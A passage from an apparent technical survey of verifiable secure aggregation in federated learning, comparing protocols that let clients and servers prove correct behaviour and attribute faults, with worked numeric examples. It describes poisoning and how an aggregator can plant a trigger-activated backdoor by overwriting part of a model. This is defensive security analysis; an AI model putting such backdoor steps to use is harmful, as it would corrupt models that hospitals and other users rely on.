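Suppose the baseline is (3, 0). A client with the model (2, 1) gets the weight 6/5 = 1.2 and contributes 1.2 × (2, 1) = (2.4, 1.2). An attacker who multiplies the same model by ten, to (20, 10), gets the weight 60/500 = 0.12 and also contributes (2.4, 1.2), so scaling up the model does not increase its contribution. The model (−2, 1) points away from the baseline, so a client that submits it contributes nothing.

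A client can submit a valid proof and still receive a weight of zero, which only means that its model disagrees with the baseline. Unusual data could explain that, but an invalid proof means that the client did not follow the protocol. VFEFL identifies every client whose encrypted model or share of the decryption key fails the check, and the aggregator asks those clients to resend it. Decryption needs a key share from every client, so a client that keeps failing the check can delay the round, but the others will know whom to exclude before they restart.

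The checks are slow. In a laptop test with handwritten digits, a client spent 88 seconds on encryption and proofs and 99 seconds on training. The aggregator needed about 10 minutes to check the encrypted models and another 17 to compute the sum. At that speed, 200 rounds would take it nearly four days. The checking time also grows with the number of parameters. Checking 1,000 parameters from one client took 1.2 seconds, so checking 10 million would take more than three hours per client in every round.

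Cai and colleagues report that random malicious models lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 per cent when 20 per cent of the clients were attackers. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker. It only limits the final model's distance from the best possible model to twice the length of the best model's parameter vector, and a model that has learned nothing, with all its parameters at zero, would meet that limit.

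| Protocol | What a client proves | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | The update is within a norm limit | The aggregator | The failure points to a client; the round may stop |
| EIFFeL | The update meets an agreed rule | The other clients and the aggregator | They leave the update out |
| ACORN | The update is within a norm limit | The aggregator, with help from clients in one version | The round aborts or continues without the cheaters, depending on the version |
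| RiseFL | Random combinations of the parameters are within a limit | The aggregator and the other clients | They exclude the client |
| BPFL | The model is close to a reference and points in a similar direction | The aggregator | It rejects the client |
| VFEFL | The client calculated its weight correctly | The aggregator | It names the client and asks for a new submission |

### An admissible update can still be malicious

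A valid proof shows that an update obeys the agreed rule, but not that the data behind it are free of tampering. If hospital 7 adds white squares to its urgent scans, relabels them as routine and trains normally, its update may well have an ordinary length and direction, and the hospital can then truthfully prove that it has met every condition.

Limits still make attacks harder. With ten hospitals and a limit of L, hospital 7 can contribute at most L/10 to the average in one round. But over 200 rounds its contributions can add up to 20L if they all point the same way.

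A limit on update length also prevents attackers from scaling up their updates, which may force them to recruit more clients. But it won't expose clients that only poison their data and send updates of ordinary length.

A stricter requirement would be a proof of correct local training, in which the hospital commits to its dataset and proves that its update came from running the agreed training program on that data. This would rule out invented updates, even those calculated to stay within every limit. Like a replay of the training, it would not rule out false labels, because it checks the computation but not whether the labels are correct.

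The commitment to the dataset would still help an investigation, even though the proof would not reveal the false labels. Hospital 7 could not replace its poisoned scans with clean ones after the complaint, so an inspector could open the commitment and find the false labels by comparing them with the original medical reports.

### How the aggregator could expose or frame a client

FedGT, BPFL and VFEFL all assume that the aggregator follows the protocol, though it may try to learn about the clients' data. An aggregator that breaks the protocol can cause each method to wrongly identify an honest client as malicious.

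In group testing, the aggregator can choose groups that expose a client's update. If one group contains clients 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another contains 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the second sum from the first reveals client 4's update. Clients can prevent this by agreeing on the groups before training and calculating r for themselves. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that the aggregator can share the grouping plan with the clients. If the groups change from round to round, the clients should check successive plans in combination.

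The aggregator can also invent test results. In the five-client example, it could frame client 2 just by reporting that all three groups tested positive. An auditor could repeat the tests if the aggregator published the group sums, the test examples and the settings, and had committed to the examples before it saw the sums. The auditor could also check the sums without seeing any update. If the three clients in the first example signed their messages of 56, 93 and 60 and nobody dropped out, anyone could add the messages and get 9. But publishing the group sums would give everyone the aggregator's more detailed view of the clients, which some hospitals may refuse to allow.

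False reports of failed proofs are easier to refute. In RoFL, BPFL and VFEFL, others can recheck each proof with the public keys and inputs. If client 3 signs its proof together with its encrypted or masked update, the aggregator can't damage the proof and blame the client, because the signature would no longer match. A signed proof that fails is transferable evidence against client 3. EIFFeL gives outsiders weaker evidence, because its check uses secret shares that the clients hold, and a court would have to rely on enough of them being honest.

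Malicious clients may try to frame others too. Nie and colleagues defend against clients that try to make an honest client fail its check. Cai and colleagues prove that other clients have practically no chance of invalidating an honest client's proof.

Neither protection helps if the aggregator sends client 3 a different reference model from the one it shows everyone else. Client 3's proof would be correct for the model it received but fail against the published one. The consortium can prevent this by protecting the reference model with signed hashes, as it does with the global model.

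In VFEFL, the aggregator could also learn a client's model by falsely reporting that the client's proof failed. The aggregator sees each client's y, which depends on the client's model and the baseline. Suppose it rejects a valid proof from a client with the model (2, 1), then asks for new proofs, first with the baseline (1, 0) and then with (0, 1). The values of y are 2/5 and 1/5, and only the model (2, 1) fits both. Recovering a large model this way would take as many requests as it has parameters, but a few well-chosen baselines could reveal selected parameters. Clients should therefore accept only one baseline per round and respond to a rejection by resending the same proof.

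If the aggregator claims that client 3 never sent a proof, the consortium needs a receipt, a witness or a public board, as it does for a missing update.

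## Cryptographic proof that the aggregator followed the rule

Even if every client proves that its hidden update is within the agreed limits, the aggregator can still corrupt the model. In *DABS*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoor that the aggregator plants without any client's help, and presented their study as the first of its kind.

The aggregator can plant a backdoor without any of the clients' data. It trains a tiny network, one neuron wide, on unlabeled public images to output a value near zero for ordinary images and a high value for images with a trigger, such as a white patch. Once the global model has nearly finished training, the aggregator overwrites a narrow strip of it with the tiny network. The rest of the model works as before, but a white patch now activates the strip and forces the label the aggregator chose.

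Sun and colleagues simulated 100 clients training a model on small colour photographs, with ten taking part in each round. The aggregator overwrote the strip every ten rounds. For comparison, they also ran attacks by a single malicious client. The table gives each backdoor's final success rate, then the loss of accuracy on ordinary images in percentage points.

| Attack | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
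|---|---|---|
| One client poisons its data | 100%, loss 1.75 | 0.02%, loss 5.98 |
| One client overwrites part of its model | 99.9%, loss 0.93 | 84%, loss 3.28 |
| The aggregator overwrites the strip once, at the end | 97%, loss 3.29 | 100%, loss 0.28 |
| The aggregator overwrites it every ten rounds | 100%, loss 0.42 | 100%, loss 0.17 |

The clients' success rates varied widely from round to round, so their final figures depend partly on when training stopped. The aggregator's advantage was clearer when the trigger was a small logo. With repeated overwriting, the aggregator still succeeded more than 99.7 per cent of the time, while neither client attack exceeded 14 per cent.

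No filter on the clients' updates can stop this attack, because the updates are all honest and the aggregator makes its change after combining them. A client that tests the new model on ordinary images would hardly notice a drop of less than half a point. An auditor who can read the updates would catch the change with the residual test, because the residual would be the overwritten strip. When secure aggregation hides the updates, the clients need another way to check the sum.

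### Tags that combine like the updates

Each client can publish a short tag of its update, calculated so that combining the tags gives the tag of the combined update. In a toy example, the tag of an update x is the remainder when 2^x is divided by 11. The tag of 1 is 2, and the tag of 5 is 10, because 2^5 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 10. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so multiplying the tags and taking the remainder again gives the tag of the sum.

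The clients multiply their published tags and compare the result with the tag of the aggregator's sum. The table applies this check to the four clients whose honest updates are all 1.

| What happened | Published tags | Combined tag | Published sum | Tag of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone was honest | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| The aggregator added 4 to the sum | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
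| Client 4 sent 5 with the correct tag | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Client 4 sent 5 with the tag of 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The check detects the aggregator's misconduct in the second row. It passes in the third, where client 4 poisoned its update but the aggregator added the updates correctly. The fourth row is the hardest to attribute because its numbers match the second row's, although the aggregator is honest.

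The toy tags are insecure because the sums 4 and 14 have the same tag. Real schemes use very large numbers or points on an elliptic curve, which makes it practically impossible to find a second sum with the same tag. They must also prevent guessing, because anyone who suspects that client 1 sent a 1 can calculate the tag of 1 and compare it with the client's tag. A Pedersen commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into each tag. The random numbers add up along with the updates, so the combined commitment still matches the sum.

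### From shared secrets to separate keys

*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes VerifyNet, from 2019, as one of the first systems to let clients check the aggregator's sum. VerifyNet used tags of this kind, but a trusted outsider had to create the keys, and the slowest operation had to run separately for every model parameter. *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues) reduced the communication by having each client commit only to a hash of its update. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in VeriFL* (Guo, 2022) then repaired a security flaw in that protocol. The repaired version withstands a limited number of malicious participants, provided the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts.

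Hahn, Kim and colleagues objected in *VerSA* that earlier checks relied on a trusted setup or on slow cryptography. Their scheme uses pseudorandom numbers, which take less computation, but every client must hold the same secret vector. If one client leaks it, the aggregator may be able to forge a result that passes the check.

Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, give each client its own key instead. An authenticator is a tag that, like a signature, only the holder of a secret key can make. Anyone can combine authenticators made with different keys and check the result against all the matching public keys. A trusted party still has to generate the system's public parameters but can then go offline.

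In each round, a client masks its update for secure aggregation and separately makes authenticators for the unmasked update. The aggregator adds the masked updates, which cancels the masks, and combines the authenticators. It sends both results to the clients, which check that the sum matches the combined authenticators. If the aggregator has changed the sum or added an update of its own, the check fails because the aggregator cannot make an authenticator under an honest client's key.

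The checks add little work. For a model with a million parameters, each client took 2.8 seconds to make its authenticators and about 10 milliseconds to check the combined ones. Combining authenticators from 1,000 clients took the aggregator about 15 milliseconds. These times do not include the secure aggregation. Clients have to round their updates before making the authenticators. Rounding to four decimal places preserved the model's accuracy, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on one set of photographs from 79 per cent to 10 per cent.

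Bottoni and colleagues treat a failed check as a sign of possible misbehaviour by the aggregator and discard the round. But their protocol doesn't force a client to authenticate the same update it masks. A client can therefore do what client 4 did in the fourth row of the table, and neither the aggregator nor the other clients can tell who caused the failure.

### Choosing the test after the sum

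Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, remove the need for a secret test vector by choosing the vector only after the aggregator has committed itself to a result. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Each client masks and signs its model, and the aggregator adds the masked models. Some masks remain in the total, so the aggregator cannot read it.
2. The aggregator sends this masked total to the clients. Each client hashes it and uses the hash to generate a random vector, V. All the clients get the same V if they received the same total.
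3. Each client multiplies V by its own model, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It masks and signs the resulting number, its check value, and sends it to the others through the aggregator.
4. The clients remove the remaining masks from the total and compare V times the total with the sum of the check values.

Suppose three clients have the models (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), which add up to (6, 3), and V is (2, 5). Their check values are 12, 6 and 9, which add up to 27. The correct total also gives 2 × 6 + 5 × 3 = 27. If the aggregator had added 1 to the first parameter, the check would give 29 and the clients would reject the total.

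An aggregator that knew V in advance could add (5, −2) instead. This changes the total to (11, 1), which still gives 27. In EIFL, however, changing the total also changes its hash and therefore V, so the aggregator would have to keep trying altered totals until one passed. This is not feasible with a realistic number of parameters and large enough numbers.

In a test with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the integrity checks took about 0.17 seconds of each client's 8.8 seconds of computation. They added about 8 kilobytes of data per client, regardless of the model's size.

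When the comparison fails, Liao and colleagues conclude that the aggregator cheated. This follows only because they assume that clients obey the protocol, which Zhang and Yu found to be a common assumption in research on checking the aggregator. If clients can break the protocol, one false check value is enough to make an honest aggregator fail the comparison.

EIFL does leave some evidence for resolving such a case, because the clients sign their masked models. An accused aggregator could publish these models and let others add them up. If the sum matched the total the aggregator had sent out, the error would have to come from a later step, for example from a false check value or incorrect data for removing the masks. This would clear the aggregator of adding incorrectly but not identify the client at fault.

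### A proof that outsiders can check

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of a comparison of tags. Each client sends the aggregator its update, a random number, a Pedersen commitment to the update and a signature on the commitment. The aggregator sees the updates in plaintext. It adds them up and proves that each commitment contains the update it used, that the total is the sum of those updates, and that the right clients signed the commitments.

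The proof is meant to prevent the aggregator from dropping an update, replacing it or inserting one of its own. A verifier can notice a dropped update only if it knows whose commitments to expect. In one version of zkFL, a verifiable lottery selects the clients for each round and publishes their keys to the computers that run a blockchain. Those computers can then check the proof without seeing any update.

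When a zkFL round fails, either the aggregator or a client may be at fault. If the aggregator sends an invalid proof, it is at fault, because it could have checked the proof first. If it sends no proof, a client may have sent the aggregator an update that does not match the client's commitment, which makes a valid proof impossible. The aggregator cannot show this to others, because clients in zkFL sign only the commitment, not the whole private message.

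### Why filtering is harder to prove than adding

These schemes prove only that the aggregator summed the updates correctly. A correct sum still includes any poisoned updates, so a consortium may prefer an aggregation rule that leaves out suspicious ones. Tags alone cannot verify such a rule. Anyone can combine tags to get the tag of a sum, but finding a median, for example, requires knowing which updates are larger, and well-designed tags reveal nothing about that.

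An aggregator that knows the updates can prove comparisons between them, but each proof takes a lot of computation. To prove that a hidden 5 is at least as large as a hidden 1, it can commit to the binary digits of the difference, 4, and prove that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they encode the difference. An ordinary program can stop at the first digit where two numbers differ, but a proof has to treat every digit alike because stopping early would reveal something about the numbers.

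The number of comparisons grows quickly. The median requires a separate ordering of the clients' values for each parameter, so a model with a million parameters requires a million orderings. Krum, another common rule, selects updates that lie close to the others. With 100 clients, this means computing distances between 4,950 pairs of updates, and each distance depends on every parameter.

Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore designed a filter around operations that take little computation to prove. It compares each client with a single reference and makes one decision per client.

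### Proving a filtered average step by step

The filter uses cosine similarity to check whether an update points in roughly the same direction as the others. Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The example below uses four clients, two parameters and a threshold of 0.5.

| Client | Update | Length | Update scaled to length 1 | Similarity to the reference | Decision |
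|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | Keep |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | Keep |
| 3 | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | Keep |
| 4 | (−20, 0) | 20 | (−1, 0) | −1 | Reject |

Each client scales its update to length 1, then publishes a commitment to each parameter of the scaled update and to the original length. The client privately gives the aggregator the values and random numbers that open these commitments.

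**Proving the similarities.** The aggregator adds the scaled updates to get the reference, here (1.6, 0). Scaling prevents client 4 from dominating the reference with a long update. Pedersen commitments are additive, so anyone can calculate a commitment to the reference from the clients' published commitments. For each client, the aggregator multiplies the reference entry by entry with the client's scaled update and adds the products to get the inner product. It commits to the results and proves that they follow from the clients' commitments.

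**Proving the decisions.** Calculating the similarity requires a division and a square root, which are awkward to prove. The aggregator avoids both by proving two equivalent conditions:

(inner product)² ≥ threshold² × (length of the reference)², and inner product ≥ 0

For client 1, the inner product is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, and its square, about 1.64, exceeds 0.5² × 1.6² = 0.64. For client 4, the square of the inner product, 2.56, also exceeds 0.64, but the inner product itself is −1.6, so client 4 fails the second condition because the value is negative. The aggregator commits to a 1 for each client it keeps and a 0 for each one it rejects. It then proves, without revealing the bits, that each bit follows from the two conditions.

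**Proving the average.** The aggregator multiplies each scaled update by its original length and its acceptance bit, so a rejected update becomes zero. The sum in the example is (12, 0), and dividing by the three accepted clients gives (4, 0). A plain average of all four updates would have been (−2, 0), which points in the opposite direction.

The number of accepted clients must also stay hidden. Anyone can add up the commitments to the bits and get a commitment to that number, m. If S is the hidden sum for one parameter and z is the rounded average, the aggregator proves that

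2 × |m · z − S| ≤ m

which means that z is within one half of the exact average. With m = 3 and S = 13, the value z = 4 passes because 2 × |12 − 13| = 2, while z = 5 fails because 2 × |15 − 13| = 4. Finally, the aggregator opens only the commitments to the average.

The filter checks direction but not length. If client 4 had sent (20, 0), it would have passed, and the average would have been (8, 0) instead of (4, 0). The aggregator could still have proved every step of this calculation. A consortium that uses the filter should therefore also limit the original length, which the clients have already committed to.

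### Accuracy under attack

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested a version with a fixed threshold on handwritten characters, tweets and an artificial dataset. Malicious clients made up 10 to 40 per cent of the total and used six kinds of attack. The table gives the average loss of accuracy compared with training without attacks, as a fraction of 1.

| Aggregation method | Mean accuracy loss |
|---|---|
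| FLAegis, the earlier filter on which the new one builds | 0.0182 |
| The provable filter | 0.0267 |
| Median | 0.0282 |
| Krum, told the true number of attackers | 0.0414 |
| Lomar | 0.1041 |
| M3D-FL | 0.1952 |
| SafeFL | 0.2187 |

Making the filter provable reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with FLAegis, which relies on operations that are impractical to prove. The provable filter's lead over the median is smaller than the variation between datasets, so it doesn't mean much. The last three methods in the table have much higher averages because each failed badly against at least one attack.

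On the handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks. In the sixth, Min-sum, attackers push their updates as far as they can without making the overall spread look abnormal. Under this attack, the share of clients classified correctly fell from about 0.91 with 10 per cent attackers to about 0.81 with 40 per cent. The model's accuracy barely suffered, but with 40 per cent attackers the filter misclassified roughly one client in five, so its results would be a poor basis for expelling clients.

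The tests did not include backdoors. One attack changed labels at random, and the other five aimed to damage the model in general. A backdoored update that points in an ordinary direction would pass the filter.

### What the proofs cost

In a prototype, the aggregator could create the proofs and others could check them within minutes. The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues also estimated the times on a rented cloud server for four combinations of model size and number of clients. The last column applies only if clients must prove that they scaled their updates correctly.

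| Parameters | Clients | Creating the proof | Checking the proof | Checking the clients' scaling proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 168 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 1,682 s |

These figures are best read as rough guides. In the prototype, the time for the two largest proofs grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but in the estimates for 100 clients, ten times as many parameters add only about a third to the time to create the proof.

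At the estimated speed, creating proofs for 200 rounds with 100 clients and a million parameters would add about eight hours, and checking them would add about five. That is acceptable for hospitals that spend months collecting scans, but the method is far from practical for models with billions of parameters.

Storage may be the tighter limit. Each client publishes one commitment of about 30 bytes per parameter. Ten hospitals training a model with a million parameters would publish about 300 megabytes of commitments per round, or 60 gigabytes over 200 rounds, not counting the proofs. If the consortium agreed to publish the reference in every round, the aggregator could use smaller commitments and proofs, but outsiders would learn more about the clients' updates.

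### The public cannot see whom the filter rejected

Anyone can check that the aggregator followed the rule, but only the aggregator knows which clients it rejected. It receives all the updates in the clear, so the protocol does not protect the hospitals' privacy from the aggregator. Everyone else sees only commitments, proofs and the final average. The protocol deliberately hides rejections even from the rejected clients, because an attacker that knew which of its updates had failed could adjust them until they passed.

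The secrecy creates a problem for attribution. The hospitals can be confident that the aggregator applied the filter correctly, but they cannot learn whether it rejected hospital 7's update once or in all 200 rounds. An honest hospital with unusual patients could have every update rejected without finding out, so it would have no reason to ask for a review.

In an investigation, the aggregator could open the commitment to hospital 7's bit for round 12 and show an auditor that it was 0, without opening anyone else's. Since the proof ties the bit to the agreed rule, the aggregator cannot invent a rejection. The auditor would then have transferable evidence that hospital 7's update pointed away from the reference in that round, though unusual data could still be the reason.

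A consortium could also publish the rejections. This would simplify the proofs, because the aggregator would no longer have to hide its decisions, and it would let rejected hospitals object. But attackers would get feedback, and an honest hospital's rejections would become public. Publishing may suit ten hospitals that know one another better than it suits a large, open federation.

### What a failed check proves

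An invalid proof is evidence against the aggregator only if everyone agrees on what it was supposed to prove. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore require authenticated inputs and a closed input set. Suppose hospital 5 posts its commitments just as the deadline passes. If one verifier counts them and another does not, they will check the same proof against different lists, and one will reject it even though the aggregator has done nothing wrong.

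The aggregator also needs the private values that open each commitment. If a malicious hospital posts signed commitments but withholds these values, the aggregator cannot create a valid proof, and the missing proof looks like misconduct by the aggregator. If hospitals must post the values on the board in encrypted form, as they can with disputed updates, the aggregator can show an auditor that the values are missing or wrong.

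An honest aggregator can open a client's commitments to show that the client scaled its update incorrectly. But this also reveals the update to everyone, which is a harsh penalty if the cause was a software fault.

| Scheme | What others can check | Does a failure name the party responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyNet and the original VeriFL | The sum | Only on the assumption that clients are honest |
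| Bottoni and colleagues | The sum of masked updates | No; the aggregator changed the sum, or a client authenticated a different update |
| EIFL | The sum of masked models | Not by itself; signed masked models can clear the aggregator of adding incorrectly |
| zkFL | The sum of committed updates | An invalid proof points to the aggregator; a missing proof may be a client's fault |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | The filter and the average | An invalid proof points to the aggregator if the inputs are authenticated and the set is closed; wrong scaling points to a client |

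The aggregator should sign its results and proofs, just as it signs the global model, so that it cannot deny sending an invalid proof and no client can forge one in its name.

### Matching the proof to the model that clients receive

An aggregator could prove that it computed a round's average correctly and then send out a model with an overwritten strip, as in Sun and colleagues' attack. The proof would still be valid because it covers only the average, so clients must check that the model they receive matches the proven average.

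In EIFL, the clients calculate the final total themselves. In the scheme by Bottoni and colleagues, clients check the sum they receive. In the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the aggregator opens the commitments to the average, so clients can compare the opened values with the commitments in the proof.

Wang and colleagues' protocol needs an extra step to let clients check the sum they receive. The aggregator sends each client the sum, a commitment to the sum and a proof that the commitment contains the correct sum. However, a client cannot tell whether the sum it received is the committed one unless it also knows the total of the clients' random numbers, which the listed messages do not include. If the aggregator also sent this total, each client could recalculate the commitment from the sum it received and compare the result with the commitment the aggregator sent.

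Once clients have a verified average, they can add it to the previous model themselves instead of accepting a finished model from the aggregator. A client that missed the previous round can download the model and compare its hash with the one the other clients calculated. The consortium should run the same check on the version it finally installs.

The starting model needs separate protection because the proofs cover only the changes made in each round. If the aggregator supplies a starting model that contains a backdoor, it can still aggregate honestly and produce a valid proof every round. Later training may weaken the backdoor, but this isn't guaranteed. The clients can avoid this risk by generating the starting model themselves from a public random number, using an agreed program.

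## Attested hardware, several servers and recomputation

A proof of correct aggregation takes minutes per round even for a model with a million parameters, and it is impractical for models with billions. The hospitals have faster ways to check the aggregator, but each requires them to trust something new. They can run the aggregation on a processor that signs a statement identifying the program it runs, or divide the work among several servers that check one another. They can also accept each result unless somebody objects, in which case they repeat only the disputed step.

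### What a protected processor signs

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in encrypted memory that the computer's owner can neither read nor change. The protected program is called an enclave. When it starts, the processor computes a hash of its code. The processor can then perform remote attestation, signing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer so that people elsewhere can check which program is running.

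Suppose the ten hospitals agree on a program that averages their updates. Each hospital checks the processor's signature, compares the hash with that of the agreed program, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The enclave decrypts the updates, averages them and returns the new model. The host, which is the company that owns the computer, cannot alter the calculation. History B, in which the aggregator receives four 1s and publishes a 2, becomes impossible if the hospitals accept only results signed by the enclave.

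A matching hash shows which program is running, but somebody still has to read the source code to judge whether the program is any good. The hospitals must also be able to build the program themselves and get the same hash. The attestation covers only the code, and the host controls everything that enters and leaves the enclave.

*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a dishonest host can still do. The host can withhold clients' messages or roll the enclave back to an earlier state. An enclave saves its data in encrypted form outside the protected memory. The host cannot read or edit the saved copy, but it can return an old one and make the enclave repeat a step.

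### Withheld updates and repeated rounds

In a test on small colour photographs, a host that knew which clients had pictures of trucks withheld their updates. The model then recognised 12.5 per cent of trucks, compared with 84 per cent under the protection that Wu and colleagues propose. When the host let through 20 random updates per round instead of 50, overall accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent. The 86.6 per cent figure equals the accuracy they report for a much longer run without an attack, so it may not be a separate measurement.

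Rollback lets the host work out updates that the enclave is supposed to hide. In the four-client example, the enclave receives 1, 1, 1 and 5 and returns the average, 2. The host then rolls the enclave back, withholds client 4's message and gets an average of 1. Client 4's update must therefore be 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 5. The host can work out every update this way with one extra run per client.

The same trick makes history C possible. The host can run the round without client 4, learn that the others sent 3 in total, and tell client 4 that total before the real run.

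A host can also repeat the random selection of clients until it gets the result it wants. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the enclave selects 10 for each round. The chance of selecting at least 4 malicious clients is about 0.8 per cent, so the host needs about 120 attempts on average.

Wu and colleagues found that in four of the five earlier systems they examined, the host could both withhold selected clients' messages and repeat an aggregation. The fifth, Google's confidential federated computations, processes encrypted data from users' devices inside protected virtual machines. By their account, its append-only ledger prevents the host from repeating an aggregation, but the host can still withhold selected clients' messages.

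### Five hosts instead of one

DIST-FL replaces the single aggregator with 2f + 1 servers, each with its own enclaves, and tolerates up to f dishonest hosts. With five servers, f is 2. One server leads each round:

1. The leader's enclave generates a random number and records it in a ledger that all the servers maintain. Every server derives the same list of clients from it, so the leader's host cannot draw again.
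2. The selected clients encrypt their updates and send them to the servers.
3. The leader tells the other servers which updates it has received. Each replies with any that are missing and a confirmation. The leader's enclave needs confirmations from three servers, counting its own, before it combines anything.
4. The leader's enclave combines the updates and records the encrypted result in the ledger before it reveals the model.

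At most two of the five hosts are dishonest, so any three include an honest one that passes on what it has received. If two dishonest hosts refuse to answer, the other three can still finish the round. Hospital 3 should send its update to all five servers, because otherwise the honest server that confirms may not have it. Wu and colleagues also describe a faster variant that skips step 3 but may leave out some updates.

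These steps prevent misconduct but do not show who is responsible for it. If too few confirmations arrive, the round cannot continue, and an outsider cannot tell whether the leader's host discarded the replies or the other servers never sent them. In one test the leader crashed, and the remaining servers waited about a second before switching to a new leader. A dishonest host that stays silent looks like a crashed one, so the hospitals can replace it but should not treat its silence as proof of misconduct.

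In a test on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84 per cent accuracy, while a single enclave took 1,210. Wu and colleagues' claim that DIST-FL matches a single enclave's performance holds only for accuracy. A version based on secure multi-party computation had reached 39 per cent after 2,097 seconds.

The hospitals must still trust the processor's manufacturer. Wu and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from traces such as timing or memory access patterns. An attacker who extracted a processor's signing key could also sign a false attestation for any program, making a guilty host appear innocent.

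Clients can use protected processors too. An earlier system, TrustFL, uses them to check clients' training periodically. Such checks can expose a client that invents its update, but not one that trains on scans with false labels, because the enclave will still run the training correctly.

### Two servers that contradict each other

Hospitals that do not want to rely on special hardware can split each update so that no single server can read it. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a computation server and a verification server, and assumes they do not collude.

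Suppose a hospital's update is 5. The hospital and the verification server both derive the random number 37 from a key they share. The hospital sends the computation server 5 − 37 = −32. Neither server can work out the 5, but their totals for all the hospitals add up to the sum of the updates. The hospital sends no more data than in ordinary training, because the verification server generates the 37 itself.

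To check the sum, the hospitals use a random test vector, as in EIFL, and split each check value between the servers as well. The hospitals derive the vector from two keys, one from each server, so neither server knows it. They download the model from the computation server and the combined check value from the verification server, and abort the round if the two do not match.

A mismatch does not show which server cheated. In the EIFL example, the correct check value was 27. Suppose the computation server changes the model so that it gives 29, while the verification server reports 27. The same two values would appear if the correct value were 29 and the verification server lowered it to 27. Each server also supplies part of the other's result, so either could have caused either error. A hospital could have caused the mismatch too, but Zhou assumes that the hospitals follow the protocol.

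The verification server may report that it sent the number 40, while the computation server reports that it received 42. Because the messages are unsigned, an outsider can't prove which report is false and can conclude only that at least one server misbehaved: dis(computation server) ∨ dis(verification server).

Signatures would narrow down who was at fault. If the hospitals and both servers signed every message, the computation server could show an auditor the masked updates and the verification server's signed contribution. The auditor could then repeat the addition to check whether the computation server had done it correctly. This wouldn't reveal any hospital's update, because the random numbers that mask the updates stay with the verification server.

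Zhou's scheme also protects the starting model. The hospitals generate it from two random numbers, one from each server, so neither server can plant a backdoor in it. However, every hospital knows the test vector. If one reveals it to the computation server, that server can alter the model without changing the check value. Zhou acknowledges that the check fails when a hospital helps a server forge the result.

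The scheme is fast. With 20,000 parameters, each hospital spent 18 milliseconds on its own computation and 9.5 milliseconds on verification.

### Filtering encrypted updates

Zhou's servers only add updates together. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lets two or more servers apply filters such as Krum or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Each client encrypts its update, sends a different part of it to each server, and publishes a commitment to every parameter. Every server must contribute to decryption, so one honest server can prevent the others from reading the updates.

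The servers can compare hidden values because each value is multiplied by the same secret number, r. Suppose two clients have the values 5 and 1, and r is 7. One server subtracts the second encrypted value from the first, and all the servers together decrypt the result, 28. Because 28 is positive, the servers learn that the first value is larger, but not that the difference is 4. The server that did the subtraction then publishes a code computed from the 28. The other servers compare this code with the clients' commitments, which combine in the same way as tags.

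If the comparison fails, an honest server withholds its contribution to the decryption and the round stops. An outsider can repeat the comparison because the codes and commitments are public, which makes this better evidence than a mismatch in Zhou's scheme. It still leaves several suspects:

- The server may have published a false code.
- Another server may have made a false contribution to the decryption.
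- The client may have committed to one update and encrypted another. The published steps include no check for this, so a malicious client could stop a round and cast suspicion on an honest server.

A client knows its own update, so with a server's help it might work out r. To prevent this, Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to each decrypted result. But their comparison equations omit this amount, so honest servers would fail the check unless it were adjusted. The commitments also contain no random number, so if clients round each parameter to one of a million possible values, anyone can find a committed value by trying all million.

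The computation and communication required depend heavily on the filter. With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters, two servers and a simple limit on the size of each parameter, a client needed about 0.2 seconds of computation and a server about 1.5. Krum required 13 gigabytes of communication with 100 clients and 0.11 gigabytes with 10. Kasyap and colleagues say that the checking effort does not depend on the number of clients, but their description of Krum requires a check for every pair of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so if each server handles 50,000 parameters, checking one server's work takes about 248 million comparisons.

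### Why a majority of servers can blame the wrong one

Blaming whichever of three servers disagrees with the other two can fail, as the Clover system shows. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) describes Clover, which splits each number into three shares and gives every server two of them. To reconstruct a total, each server gets its missing share from one of the others.

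Suppose the total is 5 and the shares are 20, 30 and −45. Server B is dishonest and sends server A a false share.

| Server | Shares it already holds | Share it receives | Total it calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 20 and 30 | −44 from B, instead of −45 | 6 |
| B (dishonest) | 30 and −45 | 20 from C | 5 |
| C (honest) | −45 and 20 | 30 from A | 5 |

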